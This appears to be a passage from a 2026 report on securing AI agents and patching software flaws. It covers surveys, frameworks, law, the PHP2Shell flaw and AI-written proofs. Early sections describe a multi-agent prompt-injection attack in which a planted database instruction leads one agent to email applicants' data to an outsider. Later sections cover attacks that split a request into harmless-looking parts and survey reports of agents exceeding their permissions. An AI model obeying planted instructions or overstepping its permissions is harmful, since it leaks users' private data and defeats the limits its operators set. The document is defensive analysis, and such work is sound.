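Companies often divide a task among several agents, and protecting each agent doesn't necessarily protect the whole system. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL: a coordinator, an agent that searched a database and an agent that sent messages. The user asked the system to summarize all job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' data to an outsider.

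The instruction didn't change the plans of the database agent or the coordinator. But the coordinator put the summary, which included the planted instruction, into its message to the third agent. That agent treated the whole message as a request from its user and wrote a plan with an extra step that sent the data to the outsider. Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, any such system with at least two agents and one source of untrusted data has some request that exposes it to this problem.

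Their repair works like a parameterised query. One agent sends another its instructions and the outside data separately, and the interpreter rejects any program that mixes them. On their version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and zero with the repair. The repair lowered the completion rate on the professional tasks by another 3.2 percentage points, or by less than one point for the two strongest models. The test used fixed attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any protection, so the results are little evidence of how much the strongest models would gain against an adaptive attacker.

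The authorisation problems Tallam describes would remain even if no model obeyed an injection. Suppose the mail assistant asks a finance agent for last year's sales figures. The finance agent can read the whole company's accounts, but the user is allowed to see only one department's. If the finance agent answers with its own permissions, the user gets figures the company didn't mean to share, without any attack. If it uses the user's permissions, every agent along the way has to pass them on correctly.

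Permissions can also change while agents are working. An employee may leave a project at noon while an agent is still writing a report from files it opened at eleven. Companies often limit this risk by letting permissions expire after a set time, but a fast agent can take many actions in a few minutes. Tallam cites a proposal to limit the number of actions instead, which reduced unauthorised operations by a factor of 120.

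Combinations of permitted steps are harder to control. In another study that Tallam cites, an attack divided a forbidden request into parts that each looked harmless, and succeeded in 71% of cases across 14 business scenarios. A rule that checks one action at a time can't detect this, so the software has to keep track of the whole task.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a system that restricts what agents may delegate and which actions they may combine. No attack succeeded against it in a comparison on AgentDojo. While under attack, it completed 58.8% of the banking tasks and 86.7% of the office tasks, about the same as Progent, which relied on handwritten policies. But those figures come from a version with simulated human approval, and real people may approve requests they should refuse.

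### Which products use these designs

The limits that AI companies have built into their products mostly restrict an agent's ability to send data out, which Willison considers the easiest part of the trifecta to restrict without making an agent much less useful. Besides its limits on web addresses, Anthropic allows its Claude Cowork agent to contact only listed websites by default. Salesforce introduced a list of trusted addresses after researchers extracted customer data through its agent in 2025. OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode goes further, but Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, said it was "not meant for everyone" because it reduces functionality, and recommended it for people at higher risk.

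Some developers also restrict agents' access to private data. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they offer a "logged out" mode in which an agent works without the user's passwords, or let users grant access to sensitive information one time only.

Designs that separate planning from reading are harder to sell as a standard feature. *Beyond guardrails* (2026), from the software company Red Hat, discusses one in which an agent without privileges turns outside text into fixed types of data, with no free text, before a privileged agent sees it. Red Hat considers this a very good pattern but says developers have to build it for each application, and agents sometimes do worse because the conversion removes context. A framework could supply CaMeL's interpreter by default, as web frameworks did with parameterised queries, but each company would still have to decide whom its mail assistant may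 write to and what it may send them.

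## Whether security practice is catching up with AI adoption

Surveys give some idea of how many companies have made such decisions, and most of those published in 2026 support the complaint that companies adopt AI faster than they secure it. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), for example, describes generative AI as "outpacing the security frameworks designed to govern it." This could mean that companies are leaving the AI they use unprotected, or that the standards for protecting it are too old or too vague.

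### What companies report

Four of the main surveys come from organisations that earn money from the problem. Darktrace sells software that detects attacks. Check Point's *2026 Cloud Security Report* (2026), which the research firm Cybersecurity Insiders produced, ends by recommending a "unified hybrid security architecture" and presenting Check Point's products for building one. Kroll sells security consulting. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, announced its poll in *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), which also advertises AI courses and three new credentials.

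Two other surveys come from bodies with less to gain. The World Economic Forum doesn't sell security products, although Accenture, which helped write its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), sells security services. *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) contains official statistics from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

| Survey | Who answered | Question, shortened | Answer | A year earlier |
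|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA | Over 3,400 people in IT audit, governance, security and privacy | Does the organisation have a formal, comprehensive AI policy? | 38% yes | 28% |
| Check Point | 1,042 security and IT professionals | Do controls check what goes into and out of language models as they run? | 17% yes, broadly | – |
| Kroll | 1,000 security decision-makers at companies with revenue of $50 million or more | How much governance is there of the AI tools people adopt? | 48% little or none | – |
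| Darktrace | Over 1,500 security leaders in 14 countries | Does the use of AI agents worry you? | 92% yes | – |
| World Economic Forum | 804 executives, officials and academics in 92 countries | Does the organisation assess the security of AI tools before deploying them? | 64% yes | 37% |
| DSIT | 2,112 UK businesses | If you use, are adopting or are considering AI, do you have security practices for it? | 24% yes | – |

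The least commercial source gives one of the gloomiest figures, so sales motives can't fully explain the pessimism. Business size probably matters more. Over half the businesses in DSIT's sample had fewer than ten employees, while the Forum mostly surveyed senior people, whose organisations are more likely to have a security department. DSIT's sample also includes businesses that were only considering AI and may have had no AI systems to protect yet.

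The answer also depends on whether a written policy counts as protection. In ISACA's poll, 90% of respondents believed that employees in their organisation used AI, while 38% had a comprehensive AI policy and another 30% had a limited one. Only 12% had a documented process for shutting down a misbehaving AI system and tested it regularly, and 56% did not know how long it would take to stop such a system during a security incident. Of the organisations Check Point surveyed, 45% had documented AI security policies, but only 14% both enforced and audited them.

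In Check Point's report, 64% of organisations had agents in pilot or production, and 20% said their application security controls protected AI agents. At least 44% therefore had agents outside those controls, although some of these were only pilots.

The report's headline figure, a 51-point "AI readiness gap", is much less useful. It is the difference between the 77% of organisations that had changed their security strategy because of AI and the 26% that considered their systems ready for it. Subtracting one from the other makes little sense, because the gap would grow to 61 points if another 10% of organisations noticed the problem and changed their strategy, even though nothing had got worse. If every organisation had ignored AI, there would be no gap.

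The incident figures are also hard to interpret. Kroll reports that 76% of organisations had a security incident involving AI applications or models within two years, and Check Point reports that 54% had confirmed at least one AI-related incident. But the most common type in Check Point's survey was the discovery of unauthorised AI use. The next was an attack that used AI-generated content, such as a phishing email, which can happen to a company that doesn't use AI. A Cloud Security Alliance survey, sponsored by the agent security vendor Zenity, is more relevant. According to TechInformed, 47% of the organisations surveyed reported a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year, and 53% had seen agents exceed their intended permissions.

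Darktrace has run its survey for three years, so the results give some indication of the direction of change. Darktrace reports "enormous progress towards maturity in some areas" and a standstill in others. The progress was in knowledge of AI and in confidence in AI-powered defence, which Darktrace sells. It calls the picture on governance inconclusive.

### A higher share and a larger number

Suppose a company's security measures cover 40 of its 100 AI systems, and a year later they cover 120 of 200. Someone who holds the growing-pains view can correctly point out that coverage rose from 40% to 60%, while a critic can correctly point out that the number of unprotected systems rose from 60 to 80.

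If *N* is the number of systems and *c* is the share covered, then

unprotected systems = *N* × (1 − *c*)

To keep the number of unprotected systems at 60 after doubling its total to 200, the company would have to protect 70% of them. If it had tripled its total to 300, it would have to protect 80%.

In ISACA's 2025 poll, 81% of 3,029 respondents believed people in their organisation used AI, and 28% of organisations had a comprehensive AI policy. If every organisation with a policy also used AI, 53 of every 100 used AI without one. In 2026 the figures were 90% and 38%, which leaves 52. Among organisations that used AI, the share with a policy rose from 35% to 42%, but the number without one hardly changed.

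This could soon improve. With 90% of organisations already using AI, adoption has little room left to grow, so nearly every further gain in policies would reduce the number using AI without one. That supports the growing-pains view if we count organisations. But organisations that already use AI can still add agents and give them more power, and ISACA's percentages don't measure that.

The same caution applies to the Forum's figures, which are the best evidence of progress. The share of organisations with no process for assessing AI tools fell from 63% to 36% in a year. If organisations have similar numbers of tools, the number of tools at organisations without a process also fell, unless the average number per organisation grew by more than 75% (63 ÷ 36 = 1.75).

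No one has good figures on that increase. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) counts the types of AI technology a business uses, so a business could run one agent or a hundred and still count as using one type. By that measure, growth looks slow, with the average among businesses using AI rising from about 1.4 types in late 2023 to 1.6 in June 2026. Many tools also never go through a formal assessment. The AIUC-1 Consortium, which develops a security standard for AI agents, estimated in a briefing that the average large company has 1,200 unofficial AI applications, according to Help Net Security.

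The UK's official statistics suggest more clearly that the number of businesses using AI without security practices for it is growing. ONS found that the share of businesses with at least ten employees that used AI rose from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026. Even if none of the businesses using AI in 2023 had such practices, about 66% of those using it in June 2026 would have needed them to keep the number without them from growing, and DSIT found that 24% had them in late 2025.

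This comparison is rough because the two surveys cover different groups. DSIT's figures imply that about 7% of all businesses had security practices for AI. That would be 66% of the businesses using AI only if about 11% of all businesses used it, and ONS found that 28% did even among those with fewer than ten employees. The number of British businesses using AI without security practices for it has therefore very likely grown.

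Most of them may not be in much danger. Of the businesses with at least ten employees that used AI, only 10% told ONS that they used it extensively. A shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements has less to lose than a bank whose agent can make payments. In the example with 200 systems, the company might have protected every agent that can move money and left 80 writing assistants unprotected. It would then probably be safer than before, despite having more unprotected systems. It might also have done the opposite and left the agents that can move money unprotected. In Check Point's survey, 12% of organisations had given agents privileged access to core systems, but nobody asked whether they had protected those agents.

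### When a protected system is still open

Counting a system as covered assumes that its controls work. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, a June 2026 report on AI agents, describes several cases in which they did not. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a community best known for its lists of common software flaws. The 2025 edition described plausible threats. The 2026 edition could draw on published flaws, vendors' warnings and reports of breaches for nearly every category of risk, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*.

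The coding agent Cursor let users list harmless commands that it could run without asking. An attacker who had tampered with the agent's environment could make one of those commands run malicious code. The list made the attack easier because it let Cursor run the command automatically. A company with such a list would have said in a survey that it restricted what its agents could do.

Another case shows why it isn't enough to ask whether organisations assess AI tools before deployment. A package called postmark-mcp, which connected agents to an email service, went through fifteen harmless versions before its publisher added a line of code that stole data. Even a careful assessment of those earlier versions would have found nothing wrong. In the Forum's survey, 40% of organisations reviewed their AI tools periodically, while 24% assessed them only once and could easily have missed such a change.

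Even periodic reviews may be too slow. In March 2026 an attacker published tampered versions of LiteLLM, a component that many agent frameworks use to reach language models. They were available for about three hours, with nearly 47,000 downloads. OWASP also found that seven of the 53 agent projects it tracked released updates at least daily. The fastest averaged one every eight hours, so a yearly assessment would examine one of about 1,100 versions. But frequent releases also let developers deliver repairs quickly.

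In Check Point's survey, 42% of organisations said that staff bypass AI security controls that slow them down. Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password company 1Password, told Help Net Security that platforms should have basic protections built in, including short-lived credentials and isolated environments for tools. Customers then wouldn't have to build these protections themselves and would have fewer reasons to avoid them.

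Security practice does not always improve with time. DSIT found that the share of small businesses with a formal cyber security policy fell from 59% to 52% in a year, and the share that carried out risk assessments fell from 48% to 41%. Those figures concern ordinary security, where the remedies are well known. Large businesses did much better. For example, 90% of them had two-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password to log in, compared with 47% of all businesses. Protection for AI could follow the same pattern, becoming normal at large companies and remaining patchy among small ones.

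### Frameworks and the products they govern

Companies can choose from a growing number of frameworks for protecting their agents, but the oldest frameworks predate the agents that companies now use them to govern. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and two widely used kinds of agent followed in early 2025, when OpenAI introduced its browser agent Operator and Anthropic introduced Claude Code.

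| Published | Framework | What it contains for agents |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Organisational duties only; voluntary |
| December 2023 | ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisational duties, which an auditor can certify |
| April 2025 | ETSI TS 104 223 | Technical and organisational requirements for AI systems in general |
| 2025 | AIUC-1 | Technical controls and outside testing |
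| December 2025 | OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Risks and suggested remedies, with no duties |
| June 2026 | OWASP report on agents, version 2.01 | A guide to threats, incidents and regulation, with no duties |
| September 2026 | OWASP Agent Control Standard | A standard for enforcing limits while an agent runs |

Guidance from NIST and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) mainly covers how an organisation should manage risk by assigning responsibility, setting up committees, documenting its systems and reviewing the results. The AIUC-1 briefing argues that this leaves out the technical controls that agents need, such as checking the details of each tool request, recording prompt injections and testing whether a failure in one agent spreads to others. For a mail assistant, checking a tool request could mean comparing the recipient's address with an approved list.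 Without such a check, the assistant could still send the contents of the inbox to a stranger, even if the company had a risk committee and complete documentation.

This criticism is fair, but it comes from a group promoting a rival standard. A competent risk committee should notice the danger and order a suitable control. General duties also stay useful longer than technical rules. NIST's framework, for example, still makes sense for agents that didn't exist when NIST wrote it, and in 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI. But in 2026, three years after the framework appeared, NIST issued a request for information because it was still collecting advice on the technical details of agent security.

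The European standards body ETSI falls between the two approaches. Its specification sets baseline security requirements for the whole life of an AI system, including a rule that a system should get only the permissions it needs on other systems. That rule is sensible for agents, but the specification covers AI systems of every kind and leaves out many of the details that matter when agents plan their own actions or pass tasks to one another.

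AIUC-1 is more specific. According to Cisco, a contributor to the standard, it requires outside testing against attacks, detection of hostile input and real-time input filtering to counter direct prompt injection. An auditor can check all three. But Nasr and colleagues got past most of the detectors they tested once they adapted their attacks, so a company could meet the detection and filtering requirements and still be easy to break into. How much the outside testing adds depends on whether the testers also adapt their attacks.

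OWASP has moved towards limiting what a deceived agent can do. In December 2025, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) published its first list of the ten main risks for agents, less than a year after the release of Operator. Prompt injection plays a part in six of the ten. In September 2026, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced a new edition of its older list for applications built on language models. For the first time, it had compared experts' ranking of risks with thousands of real incidents. Excessive agency, giving an AI system more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, ranked third. Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury said this was where expert judgement and the incident data agreed most clearly.

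Steve Wilson, who founded the list, concluded that security must assume AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and put enforceable limits on what it can reach and do. The reasoning behind CaMeL is similar. OWASP announced at the same time that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. The standard is meant to help companies enforce such limits. OWASP's guidance is free, but security vendors sponsor the project, and many of them sell products that enforce those limits.

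Standards writers responded to the security problems of AI agents faster than the software industry responded to some earlier problems. They produced guidance within about a year of the first widely used agent products, and by 2026 they were revising it with data from real incidents. By comparison, it took about six years from the first description of SQL injection for a popular free database to support parameterised queries, a defence against it. The criticism that frameworks have not kept up was therefore stronger in 2024 than at the end of 2026. It now applies mainly to companies that rely only on the older frameworks.

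### What the law requires

OWASP's June report tracks 42 regulatory instruments in ten jurisdictions. Many of the duties most relevant to AI security are to report incidents after they happen. DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, gives companies four hours to report a major incident. NIS2, which covers essential services in the EU, requires an early warning within 24 hours. Both laws also contain general duties to manage security risks, but neither specifies controls for AI agents.

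American state laws focus on the companies that develop the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will also require developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million to publish safety frameworks, as The Paypers reported in November 2026. Neither law sets rules for how the developers' customers restrict an agent, so neither covers a small company that connects one to its payroll.

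The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating the use of AI. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and its rules for high-risk systems apply from December 2027, TechInformed reports. The high-risk rules require protection against attackers who try to change how a system behaves. They cover software for screening job applicants, such as the recruiter's system in the NCSC's example, but not an ordinary mail assistant. The original deadline was August 2026, so companies have 16 more months to deploy high-risk systems before the requirement applies.

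In the United States, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is voluntary, but it now has deadlines. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Because the auditors are due a month before the standards, they may have time to prepare but will have little to audit against at first. How much the auditors help security will depend on whether the standards cover matters such as agents' permissions and testing against adaptive attacks.

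### Whether better practice reduces incidents

All these frameworks rest on the assumption that organisations that follow them will suffer less harm. Kroll's survey offers some support for this. Among organisations with very low cyber maturity, 89% had had an AI-related security incident in the past two years, compared with 54% of those with very high maturity. Mature organisations probably also notice more of their incidents, so the true difference could be larger. But they may also differ in other ways, such as the kinds of AI they use or how cautiously they use it. Even if good practice explains the whole difference, more than half of the most mature organisations still had an incident.

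The UK's figures contain another encouraging sign. AI is most common in the information and communication industry, where 58% of businesses use it, according to ONS. DSIT found that the share of businesses in that industry hit by cyber crime fell from 43% to 22% in a year. Most cyber crime is phishing, so the drop is weak evidence of how well companies protect their agents, but it does suggest that heavy AI use and better general security can go together.

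A direct test would compare, over several years, organisations that follow different frameworks. As Koyejo has acknowledged, no large study of that kind exists. It would be difficult because researchers would need to know how many agents each organisation runs and what those agents can do, and would have to define incidents the same way throughout. Reports to regulators under the RAISE Act won't provide the data needed, because they will count the most serious incidents at a few developers without showing how much AI those developers' customers use or which framework the customers follow.

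Without such a study, Koyejo relies on an analogy with multi-factor authentication. He told Help Net Security that specific, auditable controls reduced the risk of breaches in ways that general policy commitments could not. The analogy is reasonable for limits on an agent's permissions, since an agent can't misuse access it never received, but weaker for filters that an attacker can learn to evade. Koyejo also has a commercial interest, because he co-founded Virtue AI, which has published a case study on applying structured AI security controls at a financial firm. He says early adopters of technically specific standards report faster purchasing, easier audits and less friction when they deploy agents in regulated industries, which are good reasons to adopt such a standard but not evidence that it reduces incidents.

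## Whether flaws can be repaired as fast as AI finds them

Venables worries more about attackers using AI against ordinary software, a danger that companies face even if they restrict their agents carefully. Even a company that uses no AI runs a website and a mail server, and both probably contain undiscovered flaws. AI now helps both attackers and defenders find such flaws. Which side gains depends largely on how quickly defenders can repair a flaw once it is found.

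### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Before a flaw can be repaired, someone has to find it and show that an attacker could use it. The finder reports it to the software's maintainers, who check the report, then write, test and release a fix. Then everyone who runs the software has to install the new version. The people involved try to keep the details secret until the release. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) tells maintainers not to put the repaired code online before the release, because a change titled "fix SQL injection in login handler" is enough to show attackers where to look.

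AI has shortened the search for flaws more than any other step toward repairing them. In February 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source libraries with hardly any guidance, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). In July, the security firm Searchlight Cyber gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra the source code of WordPress. In just over ten hours, and at a cost of about $25, the model found an SQL injection flaw and worked out how to use it to run code on the server, as Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* reports.

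AI also speeds up the work of tracing a published fix back to the flaw, a step that only attackers take. The fix shows them which lines of code have changed. Searchlight Cyber withheld its full account of the WordPress flaw to give site owners a weekend to update, but others reconstructed the attack from the fix and began using it.

Several steps between finding a flaw and repairing it still depend on people. In the PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026), an engineer describes giving maintainers a way to reproduce each suspected flaw and leaving them to decide whether it is a security problem, an ordinary bug or a false alarm. The foundation's director says in The Straits Times' *PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with only 1 full-time staff member, director says* that PHP, a programming language for websites, receives nearly twice as many proposed code changes as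 a year ago, but the number of contributors hasn't doubled. AI can write many of the fixes, but someone still has to make sure that each fix doesn't break programs that rely on the old behaviour, and then each server's owner has to install it.

The number of known but unrepaired flaws therefore follows a simple rule:

backlog next month = backlog this month + flaws found − flaws repaired

A flaw counts as repaired here only once users have installed the fix. Suppose researchers find 100 flaws a month and users install fixes for 100, so the backlog stays the same. If AI then triples discovery to 300 and doubles repair to 200, the backlog grows by 100 a month, or 1,200 a year, even though flaws are being repaired twice as fast.

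The real increase in discovery may be larger than in this example. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* reports that the US catalogue of software flaws gained more than 17,000 entries in each of October and November 2026, about four times the monthly average for 2025. Developers have usually fixed a flaw by the time it appears there, so the figure mostly measures the work left for people who install updates. It doesn't measure how many of the new flaws are serious.

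### PHP in October 2026

About 70% of websites run on PHP. On 21 October 2026, its developers released fixes for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

Both flaws come from mistakes in handling memory. In the first, if PHP runs out of memory while processing a visitor's request, it jumps straight to a clean-up routine, even if it was halfway through building a piece of data. The routine treats the half-built data as complete, and an attacker who controls the leftover bytes can use them to take over the process. In the second, information from one request can survive after PHP has freed the memory that held it, and a later request may then use it (PHP, 2026).

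Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that PHP's developers had known about the memory problem since 2024. They didn't think it was dangerous at first, and they kept changing their minds about how to fix it without breaking other people's extensions to PHP. Their own review says that the work "stalled and restarted repeatedly over months" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*, 2026). Sagi Tzadik of the security firm Wiz told WIRED that no attacker could have used the bug, "at least, not a human one" (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, 2026). AI can therefore enlarge the backlog without finding new bugs, by making it possible to attack through old ones that people had dismissed as harmless.

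In early August, Tzadik had asked an AI agent whether a weakness in WordPress also worked against Drupal, another system for building websites. After eight hours, the agent reported that it didn't, but that PHP itself had a problem. Tzadik thought the model had made a mistake, and Wiz's staff needed several more days to understand and reproduce the flaw. Researchers at another firm, Calif, used OpenAI's model to find a related flaw. About 15 people then worked on the repair for several weeks, according to UA.News' *AI found a longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*. Freedom Bunker's *AI Discovers Critical Security Flaw Affecting Technology Behind 70% Of All Websites* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that they changed nearly 200 files. Users had a fix about eleven weeks after the agent found the flaw.

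The developers had planned to release the fixes on 22 October, but details of the flaws began to spread on internet forums, and Calif accidentally published a video of a working attack. The developers released the fixes a day early, according to Hindustan Times' *AI-powered hackers exploit PHP flaw as Europe takes government websites offline*. At least one attacker had known about the flaws even earlier. Mint's *Why a PHP bug is a business risk* reports that one of Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the flaws became public.

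In response, Finland's state IT centre closed the government's public web services, and Germany's federal IT provider took several sites offline. In the Netherlands, the Port of Rotterdam, many hospitals and the five largest political parties did the same, according to The Korea Times' *Govts, companies take websites offline over PHP vulnerabilities* (2026). The Finnish and German authorities said they knew of no successful attack, so the immediate damage came from the shutdowns. Taking a website offline was reasonable where it mainly provided information, but a hospital could not shut down all its systems.

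The expected wave of break-ins had not arrived by 26 October. Jake Knott of the security firm watchTowr gave "a firm 'No'" to the question of whether attackers had a reliable method that worked everywhere, according to SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Decoy servers run by a Dutch laboratory had received more than 50,000 attack requests, but attackers had to adapt the method to each server's configuration. At least one documented attack had succeeded by the end of the month. Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that hackers linked to China took over 25 servers in four countries by combining PHP2Shell with a flaw in Linux.

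That difficulty may not last. SC Media also reports that the security firm Trail of Bits has an unpublished attack, which its chief executive says works on ordinary production servers. So the episode is weak evidence that AI has made attacks easy on a large scale, but good evidence of how much time people need to protect themselves.

### How quickly people installed the fix

IPinfo, a company that scans the internet, followed the PHP versions that tens of thousands of websites reported over the next two weeks.

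| Websites | Fixed after two days | Fixed after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| PHP 8.2 to 8.5, with hosting companies that install updates for customers | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| PHP 8.2 to 8.5, on cloud servers that owners update themselves | 12.5% | 22.7% |
| PHP 8.2 to 8.5, on all other networks | – | 39.3% |
| PHP 5.4 to 8.1, on any network | – | 2.8% |

Some of these figures are too low. Linux distributors sometimes repair PHP without changing the version number, and IPinfo can't detect those repairs. For the newer versions, IPinfo also left out websites that already showed a fixed version on 22 October, which excludes the owners who updated fastest. But neither problem is likely to explain the gap between 96% and 23%. Most of the cloud servers that stayed vulnerable were already out of date before anyone announced the flaw.

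Censys, another company that scans the internet, also recorded a short burst of updates. Owners updated about 4.3 million PHP services on each of the first two days after the release, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). By 26 October the pace had fallen to about 346,000 a day, and some 32.4 million services still reported a vulnerable version, according to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* (2026). Of the roughly 43 million services that revealed their version, about 24 million ran PHP 8.1 or older. The PHP project no longer supports those versions. For the three most recent of them, it published only source code changes, which owners have to build into PHP themselves.

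On 26 October, five days after the release, the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were using the flaws. By then, nearly all customers of managed hosts were safe, but most owners of cloud servers were not. The average time from disclosure to attack therefore means little by itself, because some systems take much longer than others to secure.

IPinfo compared the PHP case with a deadline that owners could not ignore. After Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting certain security certificates on 27 October, the share of 643 American university web addresses that relied on them fell from 88% to 9% in a week. Most of the universities probably had staff who could make the change, unlike many small website owners. Still, the result suggests some of the delay with PHP came from a lack of urgency, which would fit the growing-pains view.

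### When the update is the attack

Installing every update immediately would solve much of the PHP problem, but it would make attacks delivered through updates worse. In March 2026, tampered versions of LiteLLM, the component that connects agent frameworks to language models, reached users as ordinary updates. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the break-in probably began with Trivy, a security scanner that the project used while preparing its releases.

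According to NHS Digital (2026), the malicious code could steal secrets from a computer and install a way to remain on it. FutureSearch says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that it was the first to report the attack to PyPI, the public repository from which Python programmers download packages. It also says the project owner's account closed a public warning as "not planned" while hundreds of bots spammed the discussion.

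Accounts differ on how long the malicious packages were available. NHS Digital says they went online at 10:39 UTC and PyPI blocked them at 13:38, about three hours later. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes, a figure its founders repeat in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). The estimated total of nearly 47,000 downloads would average about 260 a minute over three hours, or nearly 1,200 a minute over 40 minutes. Not every download means a separate victim, because automated systems often fetch the same package many times.

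Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made installation, were not affected because the image specified exact versions of its components and didn't take new ones automatically. The same practice would have left a PHP server vulnerable in October. A company can reduce this conflict by installing announced security fixes at once and waiting a few days before accepting other updates, although an attacker can label a tampered version a security fix. Patching in haste also causes accidents. IPinfo cites a statement by the US Director of National Intelligence that patching kept some systems from restarting during a days-long outage of the National Security Agency's internal network in November.

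### Why defenders may gain in the end

The optimistic view is that the bad period will end. Jake Williams, of the security firm Hunter Strategy, told WIRED that more old bugs would come to light but that "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit." If AI finds the flaws that programmers have left behind over decades, and people repair them, attackers with the same AI will eventually have less to find.

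Suppose that, in the earlier example, existing software contains 6,000 hidden flaws and programmers add no new ones. At the old pace of 100 discoveries and 100 repairs a month, clearing them takes 60 months. At the new pace of 300 discoveries and 200 repairs, researchers find the last flaw after 20 months, leaving 2,000 unrepaired, and users install the last fix ten months later. The transition is dangerous because attackers can choose from up to 2,000 known flaws, but it takes 30 months instead of 60.

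This result assumes that programmers add no new flaws. If they add 250 a month while users install fixes for 200, the total grows by 50 a month, however fast AI finds flaws. In the long run, defenders need programmers to add fewer flaws to new software or catch them before release. AI can help with that too, since developers can use it to scan code before attackers see it.

A mathematical proof about software would give more assurance than a scan. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that if AI can automate such proofs, security may no longer depend on racing to patch the next flaw. Galois works in this field, called formal verification, so it would profit if others agreed. Until recently, the main objection to formal verification was the work involved. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

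Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives the best evidence that this cost is falling. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any cause a crash. Such tests can find flaws but can't show that none remain, because even a 100-byte file can take 2⁸⁰⁰ forms, far too many to try.

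Claude turned the existing tests into precise mathematical statements, for example that a test program can't make a memory error on any input up to a certain size. It then wrote a proof of each statement, and a separate program called Rocq checked every step. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs came to 180 million lines, or almost 1.5 million per library. That is too much for anyone to read, but Rocq rejects a faulty proof no matter who wrote it, so people don't need to check the proofs themselves.

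Some of the statements were false at first because the code contained flaws that years of testing had missed. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report on the project, mentions an error in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Claude repaired such flaws, then proved the statements for the repaired code.

AI-written proofs are one of the most encouraging developments so far for the growing-pains view. Programmers have lacked an affordable way to make existing C code safe from buffer overflows without rewriting it in another language, and these proofs could provide one. Unlike a patch, which removes one flaw, a proof rules out a whole class of flaws in the code it covers, including those that a better model might otherwise find next year.

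The proofs cover much less than a whole system, though. They apply to single-threaded test programs built for RISC-V chips and running in a simplified model of Linux, while most web servers use other chips and do many things at once. Each proof also depends on its assumptions. A proof that assumed memory never runs out would not have ruled out the first PHP flaw, and a proof limited to a single request would not have ruled out the second. The proofs don't cover prompt injection either. An engineer can prove that the interpreter around an agent enforces its rules, but not that the model will judge an email correctly.

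### Attackers, small organisations and old systems

Attackers use the same models as defenders, and their job is easier in one respect, because a maintainer's fix has to work for every user and break nothing, while an attacker needs only one method that works on some servers and loses little if it fails on the rest. Defenders have the advantage when they know about a flaw privately, until someone publishes or leaks it. With PHP, that gave them several weeks to prepare, and Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, switched on protection about nine hours before the announcement, including for customers on its free plan. Such filters block known attacks without removing the flaw, but they can protect a website whose owner has never heard of the problem.

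Whether someone had the job of installing updates mattered more than an organisation's size. The Business Times' *Government websites in Europe go dark as software flaw sparks security scramble* relays experts' warnings that small websites, often on shared hosting, could take longer to install the fix. IPinfo's data only partly support these warnings. A small shop whose hosting company maintains PHP was probably safe within two days without doing anything, while a larger business with its own neglected cloud server may still be vulnerable.

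Small organisations also maintain much of the software that everyone else depends on. The PHP Foundation, for example, has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors. More AI-generated reports will not help such a project much unless somebody pays people to check them. The PHP repair went quickly once Wiz, Calif and OpenAI became involved, but companies are less likely to send engineers to help with the thousands of flaws that never make the news.

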